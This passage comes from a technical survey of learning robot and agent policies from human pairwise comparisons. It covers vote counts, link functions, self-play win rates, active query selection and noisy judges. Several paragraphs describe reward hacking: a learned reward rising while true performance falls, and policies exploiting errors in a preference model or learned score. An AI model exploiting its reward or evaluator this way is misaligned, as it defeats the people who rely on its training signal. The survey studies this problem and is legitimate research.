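If each person on a 100-person panel has a 60% chance of preferring the copy, the standard error is about five votes, and roughly a quarter of such panels would give the copy fewer than 55 votes or more than 65. Two panels watching the same two runs can therefore easily produce slopes that differ by a factor of three. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the slope takes about 2,500 votes for one pair of runs and one direction.

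A shorter step makes the estimated slope noisier. With a step of 0.01 and the same true slope, the copy should get about 51 votes. The estimated slope is −16 if it gets 46 and +24 if it gets 56. A step of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from about 2 to about 0.6, but the return may not change at a constant rate over that distance. Zhang and Ying therefore use a longer step than is usual for algorithms that can measure the return directly.

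### Why each pair of runs needs its own votes

Pooling all the votes and converting the total once is simpler but can give the wrong direction. Suppose the copy is 6 points better in one pair of runs and 2 points worse in each of two others, so its average advantage is 0.67. A large panel following the logistic curve would give it 99.8% of the votes on the first pair and 11.9% on each of the others. Its pooled share is 41%, which converts to −0.36, so the algorithm would move away from the better policy.

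Converting each share to log-odds separately recovers the differences 6, −2 and −2, and their average is correct. This corrects for single-run duels ignoring the size of an advantage, but it requires many people to judge the same pair, because a single vote gives a share of 0% or 100%, for which the log-odds are infinite.

ZPG handles unanimous votes by capping the estimated difference. For a 20-step episode worth at most one point per step, the theory allows a cap of 20 points. If a run is really 6 points better, a panel of 100 will be unanimous about 78% of the time, and the algorithm will record a difference of 20. Small panels can therefore greatly exaggerate the difference when one run is clearly better.

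### How many votes the proof asks for

After T updates, ZPG picks one of the policies it has visited at random. The expected squared length of that policy's gradient is at most of the order of

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

where H is the number of steps in an episode. More updates reduce Hd/T, more votes per pair reduce the term with M, and more pairs of runs reduce the term with N. A gradient near zero means that no small change helps much, but there may be a much better policy elsewhere.

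Reaching a squared gradient of ε takes on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ votes in total, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 20-step episodes and ε = 0.1, this is about 5 trillion votes with 3 parameters and about 8 × 10²⁴ with 100. These figures are upper bounds with the constants left out, so a real search may need far fewer votes.

The proof assumes that a small error in a share of votes leads to an error in the estimated return at most L times as large, where L is a fixed number. The logistic curve satisfies this, but near the ends of its range L is about eᴴ, or about 485 million for 20-step episodes. The stated rate leaves out L because it treats L as a constant, so it doesn't show how quickly the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer.

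### A million simulated votes per update

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a grid of 25 squares, some with random positive or negative rewards. The agent started in the middle and took 20 steps, but each move had a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. The policy had 100 parameters, one for each action in each square.

Each update used 1,000 pairs of runs and 1,000 simulated voters per pair, or a million votes. At ten seconds each, people would need about 2,800 hours for a single update. The final average returns were:

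| Method | Bradley-Terry voters, 1,000 per pair | Weibull voters, 1,000 per pair | Weibull voters, 100 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZPG, altering a few parameters at a time | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online direct preference optimisation | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

Direct preference optimisation fits a policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model, and the online version keeps collecting new comparisons. The Weibull curve is asymmetric, so the order in which voters see the runs affects their answers.

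The figures have margins of about 0.09, so ZPG's lead over the reward model is uncertain with Bradley-Terry voters. The lead is clearer with Weibull voters, but there ZPG used the correct curve while the reward model assumed Bradley-Terry. The ZPG version that alters a few parameters also scored higher with 100 voters than with 1,000, which suggests that luck during training affects the results about as much as the choice of method. With smaller panels, both ZPG policies varied more in quality during training.

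### When the assumed link is wrong

ZPG needs the correct link function, but nobody knows the exact one for human judges. With a single pair of runs, a wrong link usually changes only the size of the update. As long as the real and assumed links both give 50% when the runs are equally good, ZPG still treats a majority for the copy as an improvement.

With several pairs, assuming the wrong link can reverse the direction. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for their judges, the copy that is 6 points better once and 2 points worse twice gets 94.8%, 15.7% and 15.7% of the votes. An algorithm that assumes the plain logistic curve converts these shares to differences of 2.90, −1.68 and −1.68 points, which average −0.15. It would therefore move away from the better policy, and collecting more votes would make this error more certain.

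Zhang and Ying's (2025) *Sign-SZPO* avoids the inverse link by using only the majority vote. If the copy gets most of the votes, the algorithm adds the random change to the parameters. Otherwise, it subtracts the change. In the earlier example, panels with 55, 60 and 65 votes for the copy all lead to the same update. When the majority is right, the algorithm keeps uphill changes and reverses downhill ones, so on average the updates follow the gradient.

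A majority over single runs would still reject the copy that loses two pairs out of three. The judge therefore compares the average returns of two batches of runs, as in the backward algorithm of Zhang, Wei and Ying. The length of the final gradient is then at most of the order of

√d × ( √(H/T) + 1/(√c × N^(1/4)) + √ε )

leaving out logarithms. N is now the number of pairs of batches and c is the steepness of the link function at zero, which is 1/4 for Bradley-Terry. ε is the smallest difference between two policies that comparisons of batches can reliably detect. Only larger batches reduce it, and halving √ε may take batches 16 times as large. The best trial step also depends on the link function and on ε, so in practice someone still has to tune it.

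Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. All the policies began as imitations of an expert. Simulated judges followed either the logistic curve or a straight line, but the methods that needed a link function always assumed the logistic curve. The final returns, averaged over 50 repetitions, were:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
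|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online direct preference optimisation | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

ZPG's performance fell more than Sign-SZPO's when the judges changed, and Zhang and Ying attribute this to ZPG assuming the wrong link function. But every method received only one pair of runs per update. If each pair got a single vote, as the set-up suggests, ZPG's capped log-odds could take only two values, one positive and one negative. Like Sign-SZPO, ZPG would then have used only the sign, and the wrong link function could have affected only its step length. A better step length might have removed much of the difference.

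The reward-model method ended up worse than the imitation policy it started from, although its learned reward kept rising. Zhang and Ying call this reward hacking. One pair of runs per update is also very little data for both a reward model and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the result doesn't show how the usual pipeline would perform.

### What comparisons can achieve at best

The large numbers of votes might be due to these particular algorithms. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied what any algorithm could achieve. They considered problems with a single, rounded peak and judges who see differences in quality with some noise. When two options are close in quality, such a judge's margin over chance is roughly proportional to the difference.

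They proved that for any algorithm there is a problem on which its expected shortfall from the best quality after T duels is at least of the order of √(d/T). The proof places the peak at one of at least 2^(d/8) positions and shows that each duel gives very little information about which position it is. Twice as many parameters therefore require twice as many duels for the same shortfall, and halving the shortfall requires four times as many.

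Their own algorithm picks one parameter at random and searches for its best value by narrowing down an interval. It repeats each comparison until the answer is clear. If two settings are almost equally good, this could continue indefinitely, so the algorithm compares several evenly spaced settings, which can't all be nearly equal on a rounded peak. Its shortfall is at most d times the lower bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

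For a shortfall of 0.1, leaving out the same factors, the two results give:

| Parameters | Duels any algorithm needs in the worst case | Duels that suffice for their algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 100 trillion |

If the judge gave noisy scores instead of comparisons, the lower bound on the shortfall would still be on the order of √(d/T). With noisy measurements of the gradient itself, the shortfall can fall in proportion to 1/T. Progress is therefore slow mainly because there are no gradient measurements, rather than because the judge gives comparisons instead of scores. The shortfall could fall exponentially if judges were equally reliable however small the difference between two policies, but this is unrealistic when the policies behave almost identically.

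The number of comparisons needed still depends on the number of parameters when people choose from a larger set. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves a lower bound that also covers questions asking which of several options is best. Assuming that only a few parameters matter at any point is one way to reduce the number of comparisons. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses this assumption to estimate the gradient's direction from comparisons.

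Less is certain about problems with many peaks, which are more typical of neural networks. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) gives an upper bound with a term that grows with d², while the 2012 result implies only a dependence on d. The paper conjectures a matching lower bound but doesn't prove it. Its setting differs from ZPG's, but the comparison suggests that the d⁸ in ZPG's bound comes from the method or the proof rather than from a basic limit.

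Researchers have nevertheless applied the approach to language models, which can have billions of parameters. *ComPO* (2025) uses comparisons to adjust such models to people's preferences, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) continues this work.

### Rewarding a run for its win rate

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't try random changes to the parameters. It makes the actions in successful runs more likely, which can be much more efficient when there are many parameters, but it needs a reward. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a run's win rate against the policy's other runs. Their method, self-play preference optimisation, works as follows:

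1. Keep a queue of recent runs, typically 10 to 100.
2. Make a new run with the current policy and compare it with every run in the queue.
3. Set its reward to its share of wins minus its share of losses.
4. Divide the reward equally among the steps of the run and pass it to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
5. Add the new run to the queue and drop the oldest.

If a 200-step run wins 7 of 10 comparisons, its reward is 0.4, or 0.002 per step. The runs in the queue get better as the policy improves, so the same run might later win only 2 of 10 and get a reward of −0.6. The method uses the win rate directly, so it needs no link function. Like any ranking by win probability, it can rank a policy that often wins by a small margin above one with a higher average return.

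The aim is to find a von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over policies that no policy beats more than half the time. Swamy and colleagues prove that this requires training only one policy, rather than two against each other, which is often unstable. One is enough because the game has the same rules for both players, so two policies that started out identical and learned in the same way would always make the same updates.

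Their guarantee applies to the average of all the policies from training. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that mostly behaves like B will shift towards A, then towards C, and then back towards B. A random choice among the policies from training can be good against every opponent even if no single one is. But in practice the method keeps only the policy that does best on validation data, and the guarantee doesn't cover that policy.

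The guarantee also requires a lot of training. For 10-step episodes and four actions, it takes about 887,000 updates to ensure that the average policy wins at least 45% of the time against any opponent. This assumes exact win rates at every update and separate action probabilities for every possible history of the episode.

Swamy and colleagues compared their self-play method with training on a reward model that they updated continuously. With three options and circular preferences, self-play came very close to the von Neumann winner, while training on the reward model usually produced a policy that always chose the same option. On simulated robot tasks where the judges preferred the run with the higher true reward, self-play learned at least as fast.

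In another test, the judges wanted as much reward as possible early in the run but no more than a set amount in the last quarter. Policies trained by self-play learned to change their behaviour late in the run, but those trained with the reward model often did not. The reward model scored single steps, so it had trouble representing a rule about a whole section of the run.

Self-play did worse when some answers were wrong. If a judge gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, a run that should win 80% of its comparisons wins only 68%, while an average run still wins 50%. The order stays the same, but the difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18, and a short queue gives a noisy estimate of it. A reward model can average out errors over many earlier answers. With noisy judges, self-play matched the reward model on some tasks and was clearly worse on others.

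These tests used a program that knew the true reward or the preference rule, instead of people, to answer every comparison, and they set no limit on the number of comparisons for either method. With a queue of 10, a thousand training runs require 10,000 comparisons, which would take a person about 28 hours at ten seconds each. A queue of 100 would take 278 hours, and robot training often takes far more than a thousand runs.

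For practical use, Swamy and colleagues suggest training a preference model on human answers or asking a language model to compare the runs. Because a preference model looks at two runs together, it can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, which a reward model cannot. But it still only stands in for human judges, and the policy may learn to produce runs that win only because the model misjudges them.

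## Saving human judgments by estimating which policies are promising

Most of the searches described so far show a judge every new policy, even one that gets stuck in the same corner as ten earlier policies. An algorithm that learns from the judge's past answers can predict that such a policy is probably bad. It can try many policies on its own, discard those that look poor and show the judge only the most promising. This requires more robot runs but fewer human judgments, which helps when a person's time is worth more than the robot's.

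### Describing a run by how the robot spends its time

In their 2011 method, preference-based policy learning, Akrour and colleagues had swarms of small, cheap robots in mind. A simulator of a whole swarm is slow and inaccurate, and nobody can demonstrate what a single member should do, because people know only what they want the swarm to achieve. The aim was to find a good policy with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings from an expert. The method repeats four steps:

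1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert places it in a ranking of all the policies demonstrated so far.
3. A program fits a score to the ranking.
4. The robot tries out many new policies by itself and picks the next one to demonstrate, using the score and a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour.

The third step depends on how the program describes a policy. The maze robot's policy was a small neural network with 121 weights. Two policies with almost the same weights can behave very differently, because a tiny change in one weight can make the robot turn right instead of left at an obstacle, and everything after that turn is different. This is a drawback of the obvious choice, which was to learn a score from the weights.

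Akrour and colleagues describe the behaviour instead. At every step, the robot records the readings of its eight infrared sensors and the commands to its two motors. The program compares these ten numbers with the kinds of moment on its list. If the new moment differs from every listed kind by more than 0.45 in at least one number, the program adds it to the list. The program then represents a run as a histogram of the fraction of time the robot spent in each kind of moment. The list stayed below 1,000 kinds, and nobody had to define features such as walls or corridors.

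Suppose the list has only three kinds of moment, and the expert prefers run A to run B:

| Run | Moving along a wall | Moving in the open | Stuck against a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The score multiplies each fraction by a weight and adds up the results. The expert's answer becomes a constraint:

score of A − score of B ≥ 1

Many sets of weights satisfy this, and the program takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Here the weights are 0.95, 0.24 and −1.19, which give A a score of 0.52 and B a score of −0.48. The program can now score runs that the expert has never seen. A run with fractions of 70%, 25% and 5% gets 0.67, so it is worth showing to the expert. A run that is stuck 80% of the time and splits the rest equally gets −0.83, so the expert doesn't need to watch it.

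A ranking of t policies gives t(t − 1)/2 constraints, or 741 for 39 policies. The program may violate some of them, with a penalty for each, so one odd answer doesn't make the problem unsolvable.

### A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour

A kind of moment that no demonstration has included gets a weight of zero. The score alone therefore gives no credit for discovering something new, such as the first sight of the target. To encourage discovery, the search maximises

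score + α × (difference from the most similar demonstrated policy)

The difference between two policies depends on which kinds of moment they include. If a kinds appear only in the first, b only in the second and c in both, it is

(a + b − c) / ( √(a + c) × √(b + c) )

Two policies that each include the same ten kinds have a difference of −1. The difference is 0.8 if they share four of the ten and 2 if they share none. The factor α rises after a demonstration that improves on the earlier ones and falls a little after each failure.

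Akrour and colleagues prove that this works on a toy problem, a row of N squares where the policy chooses left or right in each square and the expert prefers runs that get further right. A random mutation of the best policy so far gets exactly one square further with a probability of at least 1/(eN), where e is about 2.72, or about 1 in 27 for ten squares. The new policy's score equals the old one's because the extra square has no weight yet, and the bonus breaks the tie in the new policy's favour. The proof covers only this problem and requires a small enough α.

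The search finds candidates using an evolution strategy that creates seven new policies per generation. In the maze, it ran for ten generations between demonstrations, so the robot tried 70 policies for each one the expert saw.

### Thirty-nine demonstrations instead of 140

Akrour and colleagues tested the method in a simulator, with a program as the judge, although the method is meant for robots without a simulator. They averaged the results over 41 repetitions.

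In the maze, each run lasted 2,000 steps, about twice as long as an ideal robot needs to reach the target. The judge preferred the run that reached the target sooner or, if neither reached it, the run that came closer. It declared a tie if the difference was less than 50 steps or 50 units of distance. The search reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average. A baseline that ran the evolution strategy on the judge's answers, without a learned score, needed 140.

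In the second task, two robots running the same policy had to explore an arena together. The judge counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were close. The task is difficult because the robots' sensors can hardly distinguish another robot from an obstacle, and most policies never bring the two together. The learned score reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold on this task.

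The description of behaviour was essential. In the maze, when Akrour and colleagues learned the score from the 121 network weights instead, the search was no faster than the baseline. Choosing the first two policies carefully made almost no difference after the first few demonstrations.

They also tried novelty search, which ignores the judge's preferences and always demonstrates the policy least like the earlier ones. It did worse than the judgment-only baseline in both robot tasks, but on a small 4 × 4 grid it found an optimal policy sooner than preference-based policy learning did, after about 20 demonstrations rather than 30. A 16-step run on this grid has over four billion possible sequences of moves but only 6,334 distinguishable histograms, so trying something different every time soon leads to the goal. After 100 demonstrations, though, novelty search had found only two optimal policies,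 while preference-based policy learning had found about 25.

### What a demonstration costs

The figures of 39 and 140 count demonstrations, not duels, and the learned score saved no duels in the maze. In preference-based policy learning, the expert places each new policy in a complete ranking. If there are no ties, ranking 39 policies takes about 154 duels on average, even with the most efficient sorting method. The baseline only requires comparing each new policy with the best one so far, so its 140 demonstrations take 139 duels.

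It did save watching time. If a real robot took ten steps a second, each run would last 200 seconds. Watching 39 runs would take the expert a little over two hours, and watching 140 would take almost eight. This assumes the expert can remember the earlier runs well enough to rank new ones against them, which is easy for a program but may not be for a person.

With 70 trials for each demonstration after the first two, the robot needs about 2,600 runs for 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for the baseline. At ten steps a second, these would take one robot six days of continuous driving. A swarm could share the trials, but if a single robot wears out or needs someone to put it back at the start, the extra runs would add a lot of wear or labor to save five or six hours of watching.

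### Showing the policy most worth the risk

The following year, Akrour and colleagues introduced APRIL (active preference-learning based reinforcement learning) to reduce the number of answers needed from the expert. The expert compares each demonstration only with the best one so far, so each demonstration requires one answer. APRIL also has a better rule for choosing which demonstrations to show.

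The earlier method uses a single set of weights, but after a few answers many different sets are still consistent with what the expert has said. APRIL takes this uncertainty into account. Suppose three sets of weights are equally plausible, and they give the following scores:

| | Weights 1 | Weights 2 | Weights 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run so far | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cautious candidate | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
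| Risky candidate | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The cautious candidate has the higher average, but APRIL shows the risky one. If the risky one turns out badly, the expert will reject it and the robot will still have its best run, with a score of 5. The value of showing the risky candidate is therefore the average of 9, 5 and 5, or 6.3, compared with 5.5 for the cautious one. This value, called the expected utility of selection, rewards exploration without a separate bonus, because a run is worth showing if it might be much better than the current best.

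Averaging over every consistent set of weights is impractical when there are hundreds of weights, so APRIL uses only two sets. It fits one as if the expert had preferred the new run and the other as if the expert had preferred the old run. It then scores the new run with the first set and the old run with the second, and adds the two scores, giving more influence to the one whose assumed preference fits the earlier rankings more easily.

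In an artificial test with 1,000 candidates, this shortcut did about as well as averaging over thousands of sampled weight sets. But random choice became more competitive as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100. The maze robot's histograms had up to 1,000 dimensions, so APRIL's rule might have helped less there.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on the weak car in the valley and the simulated cancer treatment, and averaged the results over 101 repetitions. The judge was again a program. For the car, it preferred the run that reached the top sooner or came closer to it. For the patients, it preferred the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. They mainly compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration and looks for a reward function that explains it.

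| Task | Iterations, inverse reinforcement learning | Iterations, APRIL |
|---|---|---|
| Car in the valley | 7 | 15 |
| Cancer treatment | 2 | 15 |

So APRIL caught up after about 15 either-or answers, without being shown a good run. The standard evolution strategy CMA-ES, with the same judge, didn't catch up on either task. APRIL's result is encouraging for cases where an expert can't demonstrate the task. But the experiments didn't include preference-based policy learning or a version of APRIL that chose its demonstrations at random, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the new rule and how much from learning a score at all.

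### Estimating the policy the judge has in mind

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) assumed that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state. Their algorithm tries to work out the target policy's parameters rather than score runs by what they contain.

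The distance between two runs is the sum, over all steps, of the distance between their states plus the distance between their actions. For a candidate setting θ of the parameters, let d(A, θ) be the average distance between run A and the runs that θ itself produces from the same start. If θ is the target, then

P(judge prefers A to B) = Φ( (d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ measures how often the judge errs on close calls.

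Suppose there are only three possible settings, all equally likely at first, and σ = 1. The judge compares A with B and prefers A:

| Setting | Distance to A | Distance to B | Chance of this answer | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 98% | 60% |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 50% | 31% |
| R | 3 | 2 | 16% | 10% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which here divides each chance by the sum of all three because the settings started out equally likely. One answer therefore changes the probability of every setting, including settings whose runs no judge has compared. With continuous parameters, the algorithm can't list all the settings, so it samples from the distribution and finally returns the most probable policy it has sampled.

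Wilson and colleagues proposed two rules for choosing what to ask the judge. The first, query by disagreement, draws a starting state and two policies from the current distribution. If the two policies would produce clearly different runs from that state, the judge compares the runs. Otherwise, the algorithm draws again. This also spares the judge from comparing runs that look the same. The threshold for a clear difference corresponds to a 95% value on the normal curve, so for σ = 1 the runs must be at least 1.64 apart on average.

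The second rule, expected belief change, generates a set of possible questions and calculates how much each answer would change the probabilities. In the example, the answer "A" changes the probabilities by a total of 0.53, and "B" would have changed them by 0.63. Given the current probabilities, "A" has a 55% chance and "B" a 45% chance, so the expected change is 0.58. If all three settings had given A the same 98% chance, neither answer would have changed the probabilities. This rule takes about ten times as long to compute as the first.

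The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, but the judge's work is light because the runs are short. In two of the four tests, they lasted only 10 steps. The bicycle runs lasted 300 steps, but the simulator's time steps are so small that this was only a few seconds of riding.

### When choosing the question helps

Wilson and colleagues compared the two rules with random questions on four standard control problems, again with a simulated judge. All three approaches eventually learned the target policy, but the benefit of choosing varied greatly:

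| Task | Parameters | Benefit of choosing the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Car in the valley | 16 | More than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen by expected belief change |
| Pole on a cart | 12 | Large |
| Two-link robot swinging into a handstand | 12 | Small, as 25 random questions were enough |
| Balancing a bicycle | 100 | Small |

In the car problem, many policies left the car at the bottom of the valley, so two random policies usually produced runs that looked alike, and the judge's answer gave little information. The bicycle runs began close to balance, where a bad policy quickly made the bicycle fall and good policies weren't rare, so almost any pair of runs was informative.

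The random baseline was also handicapped because it drew its policies from the initial distribution throughout, while both rules drew theirs from the distribution as updated by the answers. Some of the rules' gain may therefore have come from comparing more sensible policies, and a fairer baseline would have drawn random pairs from the updated distribution. The simulated judge also used the distance formula that the algorithm assumed, with hand-designed target policies that performed almost perfectly. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues doubted whether the method would work with real people or on complex tasks.

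Later results on choosing which questions to ask are also mixed. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this made the final policy worse than asking about random clips. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared chosen questions with random ones for five methods of measuring a reward model's uncertainty. Choosing questions helped the model predict preferences with three of these methods, but not with the other two, including the paper's own.

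With language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a rule that finds cases where the policy is uncertain, then filters them by the difference in predicted reward. The rule struggled to improve on random selection with the same number of comparisons, possibly because a well-trained model already produces varied and relevant answers, so random pairs are informative, as they were for the bicycle. Choosing which comparisons to request seems most useful early in a search, when most policies fail in the same way.

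### Are these scores reward models under another name?

These methods arguably no longer search directly from comparisons, because they learn a score from the judge's answers and then look for policies that score well. Christiano and colleagues describe their reward-model pipeline as following the same basic approach as APRIL, and the mathematics largely supports that description.

Take the histogram score of a run with H steps. The time spent in each kind of moment is a count of steps divided by H, so

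score = (1/H) × (sum of the weights of all the steps)

In the earlier example, a step along the wall contributes 0.95/H, and a step stuck against the wall contributes −1.19/H. If all runs have the same length, these are ordinary rewards for single steps, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm could use them unchanged. The same sum appears in APRIL's comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, whose learned reward also adds up to a weighted score for the whole run.

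Wirth and colleagues object to this reading in one part of their survey, because the fractions depend on the length of the run. That matters when lengths vary, as they did for the car, whose run ended when it reached the top of the hill. Two runs with the same fractions get the same score even if one takes twice as long, while fixed rewards for each step would give the longer run twice the total. But every run in the maze lasted 2,000 steps, so dividing by the length made no difference there.

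These weights change as the expert sees better policies. Akrour and colleagues point out that a kind of moment may look valuable early in training and lose its weight later. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues also changes throughout training, so the objection that a reward should be fixed would apply to both approaches.

Wilson's method fits the description less well. Closeness to the target policy is a sum over steps, so it can be read as a reward, but no algorithm searches for runs that maximise it, and so none searches for behaviour that scores well by mistake. The answers change the probabilities of parameter settings, and the algorithm returns a probable setting. That setting can still be wrong, for example if the distance measure doesn't capture what the judge cares about.

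### What the search does with the score

The other two methods use the score differently from the pipeline. An evolution strategy receives one number for a whole run, so it never has to estimate how much reward will follow from a particular moment. That estimate is unreliable in the maze because different places can give the robot the same sensor readings, but a search over whole policies can still find a policy that happens to work.

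This affects how easily the search finds a high-scoring run, but not which runs score highly. If the score is wrong, a perfect evolution strategy and a perfect reinforcement-learning algorithm will both find the same bad behaviour. The histogram score has a built-in weakness because it is a weighted average, which can never exceed its largest weight. In the example, the highest-scoring run would spend all its time moving along a wall, so a robot that circled a pillar for 2,000 steps would score 0.95, well above run A.

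Both kinds of score also let old answers apply to new policies, which a plain ranking doesn't. Akrour and colleagues note that their score doesn't depend on how the policy is built, so someone could replace the neural network with another kind of controller and keep the weights. Wilson's probabilities are tied to one particular set of parameters, so they would not carry over. The histogram weights can be read as rewards for single steps, so they can also be transferred to other tasks somewhat as a reward model can, if the sensor readings mean the same thing there.

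The main practical difference is how far the search can go before a person checks the result. Picking the highest of many estimated scores tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose 70 candidates are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be too high by about 2.4 points on average, and with a million candidates by about 4.9. Real errors aren't independent, but a longer search still generally has more chances to find a policy whose score is too high.

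In the maze, the expert saw the winner after every 70 trials. If the robot had learned to circle a pillar, the expert would have ranked that run near the bottom, and the next score would have taken that ranking into account. The mistake would have used up one demonstration. In the pipeline, the policy may change many times before people see even a few short clips of the result.

But this protection comes from the schedule of demonstrations, not from the type of score. Running the evolution strategy for thousands of generations between demonstrations would remove most of it, and a reward-model pipeline could gain some of it by regularly stopping to let a person compare whole runs of the new policy with the old one. Preference-based policy learning and APRIL are therefore best described as reward modelling with frequent human checks. They still have a reward model that the search could exploit,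 and the checks are only as good as the person watching. The judges in these experiments were programs that saw the robot's true position and, in Akrour's tests, never made a mistake. Later, researchers tested an error-tolerant version on a physical robot and used related methods to tune walking gaits with human users.

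## Getting reliable judgments from people who err, tire or cannot decide

A program that judges the maze robot by its true position gives the same answer every time it sees the same two runs. A person may press the wrong button, change their mind after an hour or see no difference between the runs. The remedy depends on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Example | Effect of asking more questions |
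|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The judge means A but presses B | Slips average out |
| Near-tie | Both robots reach the target within a second of each other | Answers average out, but slowly |
| Drift | After an hour, the judge starts to mind small collisions | Old and new answers conflict |
| Disagreement | One judge wants speed and another wants smooth driving | The result depends on the mix of judges |
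| Shared bias | Every judge watches from above and misses the robot scraping a wall | The result settles on the wrong answer |

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose policy A should win a share p of its duels against B, but the judge reverses a fraction e of the answers at random. A's observed share of wins is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Slips therefore multiply the margin by 1 − 2e. The number of duels needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so slips multiply it by 1/(1 − 2e)². For a true win probability of 70%, Hoeffding's inequality gives these numbers of duels for a 95% guarantee:

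| Answers reversed | Observed win probability | Duels needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 185 | – |
| 10% | 66% | 289 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 62% | 513 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 1,153 | 6.3 times |

If the slip rate is below 50% and the same for every pair, slips never change which policy is ahead. All the margins shrink by the same factor, so the Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners stay the same. But people err more often on close calls, and that can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of a careful and a hasty judge.

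Asking a judge about the same two runs three times and taking the majority answer reduces a slip rate of 20% to about 10%. With one answer per pair of runs, a judge who slips 20% of the time needs 2.8 times as many pairs and answers as a judge who never slips. With three answers per pair, the same judge needs only 1.6 times as many pairs but 4.8 times as many answers. Repeating questions is therefore worthwhile when runs are hard to produce, but otherwise it's better to show the judge new runs.

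Neither approach corrects a bias that judges share. More answers only narrow the confidence interval around the biased win rate. If A is better but the bias makes it win only 45% of comparisons, B will get the majority about 82% of the time with 100 answers and 99.9% of the time with 1,000.

### A robot that expects mistakes

*Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) extended APRIL to allow for an expert's errors. In the new method, called interactive Bayesian policy search, the expert still compares each new run with the best one so far, and the robot still scores runs by the time they spend in each kind of situation.

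The new part is a threshold. If the true difference in score, z, is above the threshold, the expert always answers correctly. Below it, the chance of a correct answer falls in a straight line to 50% at z = 0. The robot doesn't know the threshold, so for each answer it treats every value from 0 to M as equally likely. For differences between 0 and M, this gives

P(correct answer) = ½ + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M/z))

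With M = 0.5, as in their robot experiment, the expert is right 55% of the time when the difference is 0.01, 76% when it is 0.1 and 92% when it is 0.25. A set of weights that contradicts an answer by 0.1 becomes less likely but remains possible, whereas a model that assumed the expert never errs would rule it out after a single contradiction.

In a test of the method, an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. A policy assigned one of five moves to each of 16 situations, so there were about 153 billion possible policies. After each run of 80 steps, the expert touched the front sensors for "better" or the back sensors for "worse", then put the robot back at the start.

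In all five repetitions, five answers were enough for the robot to find a policy that reached the target. In one repetition, the expert mistakenly preferred a run that spent much less time at the target. The weight for having no target in sight then rose above all the others and the next policy did poorly, but the robot recovered one answer later.

This was the only mistake that Akrour and colleagues reported in roughly 35 answers, but the task was easy and they acted as the experts themselves. They also didn't run the robot without the error model, so the experiment doesn't show that the model caused the recovery. A companion paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, reports that trying APRIL on a robot showed that errors could not be ignored, but gives no figures.

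Akrour and colleagues varied the error model in a simulated world of 25 squares, with a program as the expert. Learning speed depended mainly on how reliable the expert really was. But the same expert made more mistakes when the robot assumed it was unreliable, because the robot learned more slowly and kept showing it poor runs that were hard to tell apart. The error rate therefore depends partly on which runs the expert is asked to compare. They considered the start of training the most delicate stage, because all the runs are bad.

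### Walking gaits chosen by their wearers

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves the legs of the person inside it. Only the wearer can tell whether a gait is comfortable, so comparisons are a natural way to tune it. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) had three able-bodied people try step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each trial, the wearer compared the gait with the previous one and could suggest a longer or shorter step. The algorithm used these answers to estimate a score for each gait, assuming that similar gaits have similar scores, and chose the next gait using those scores.

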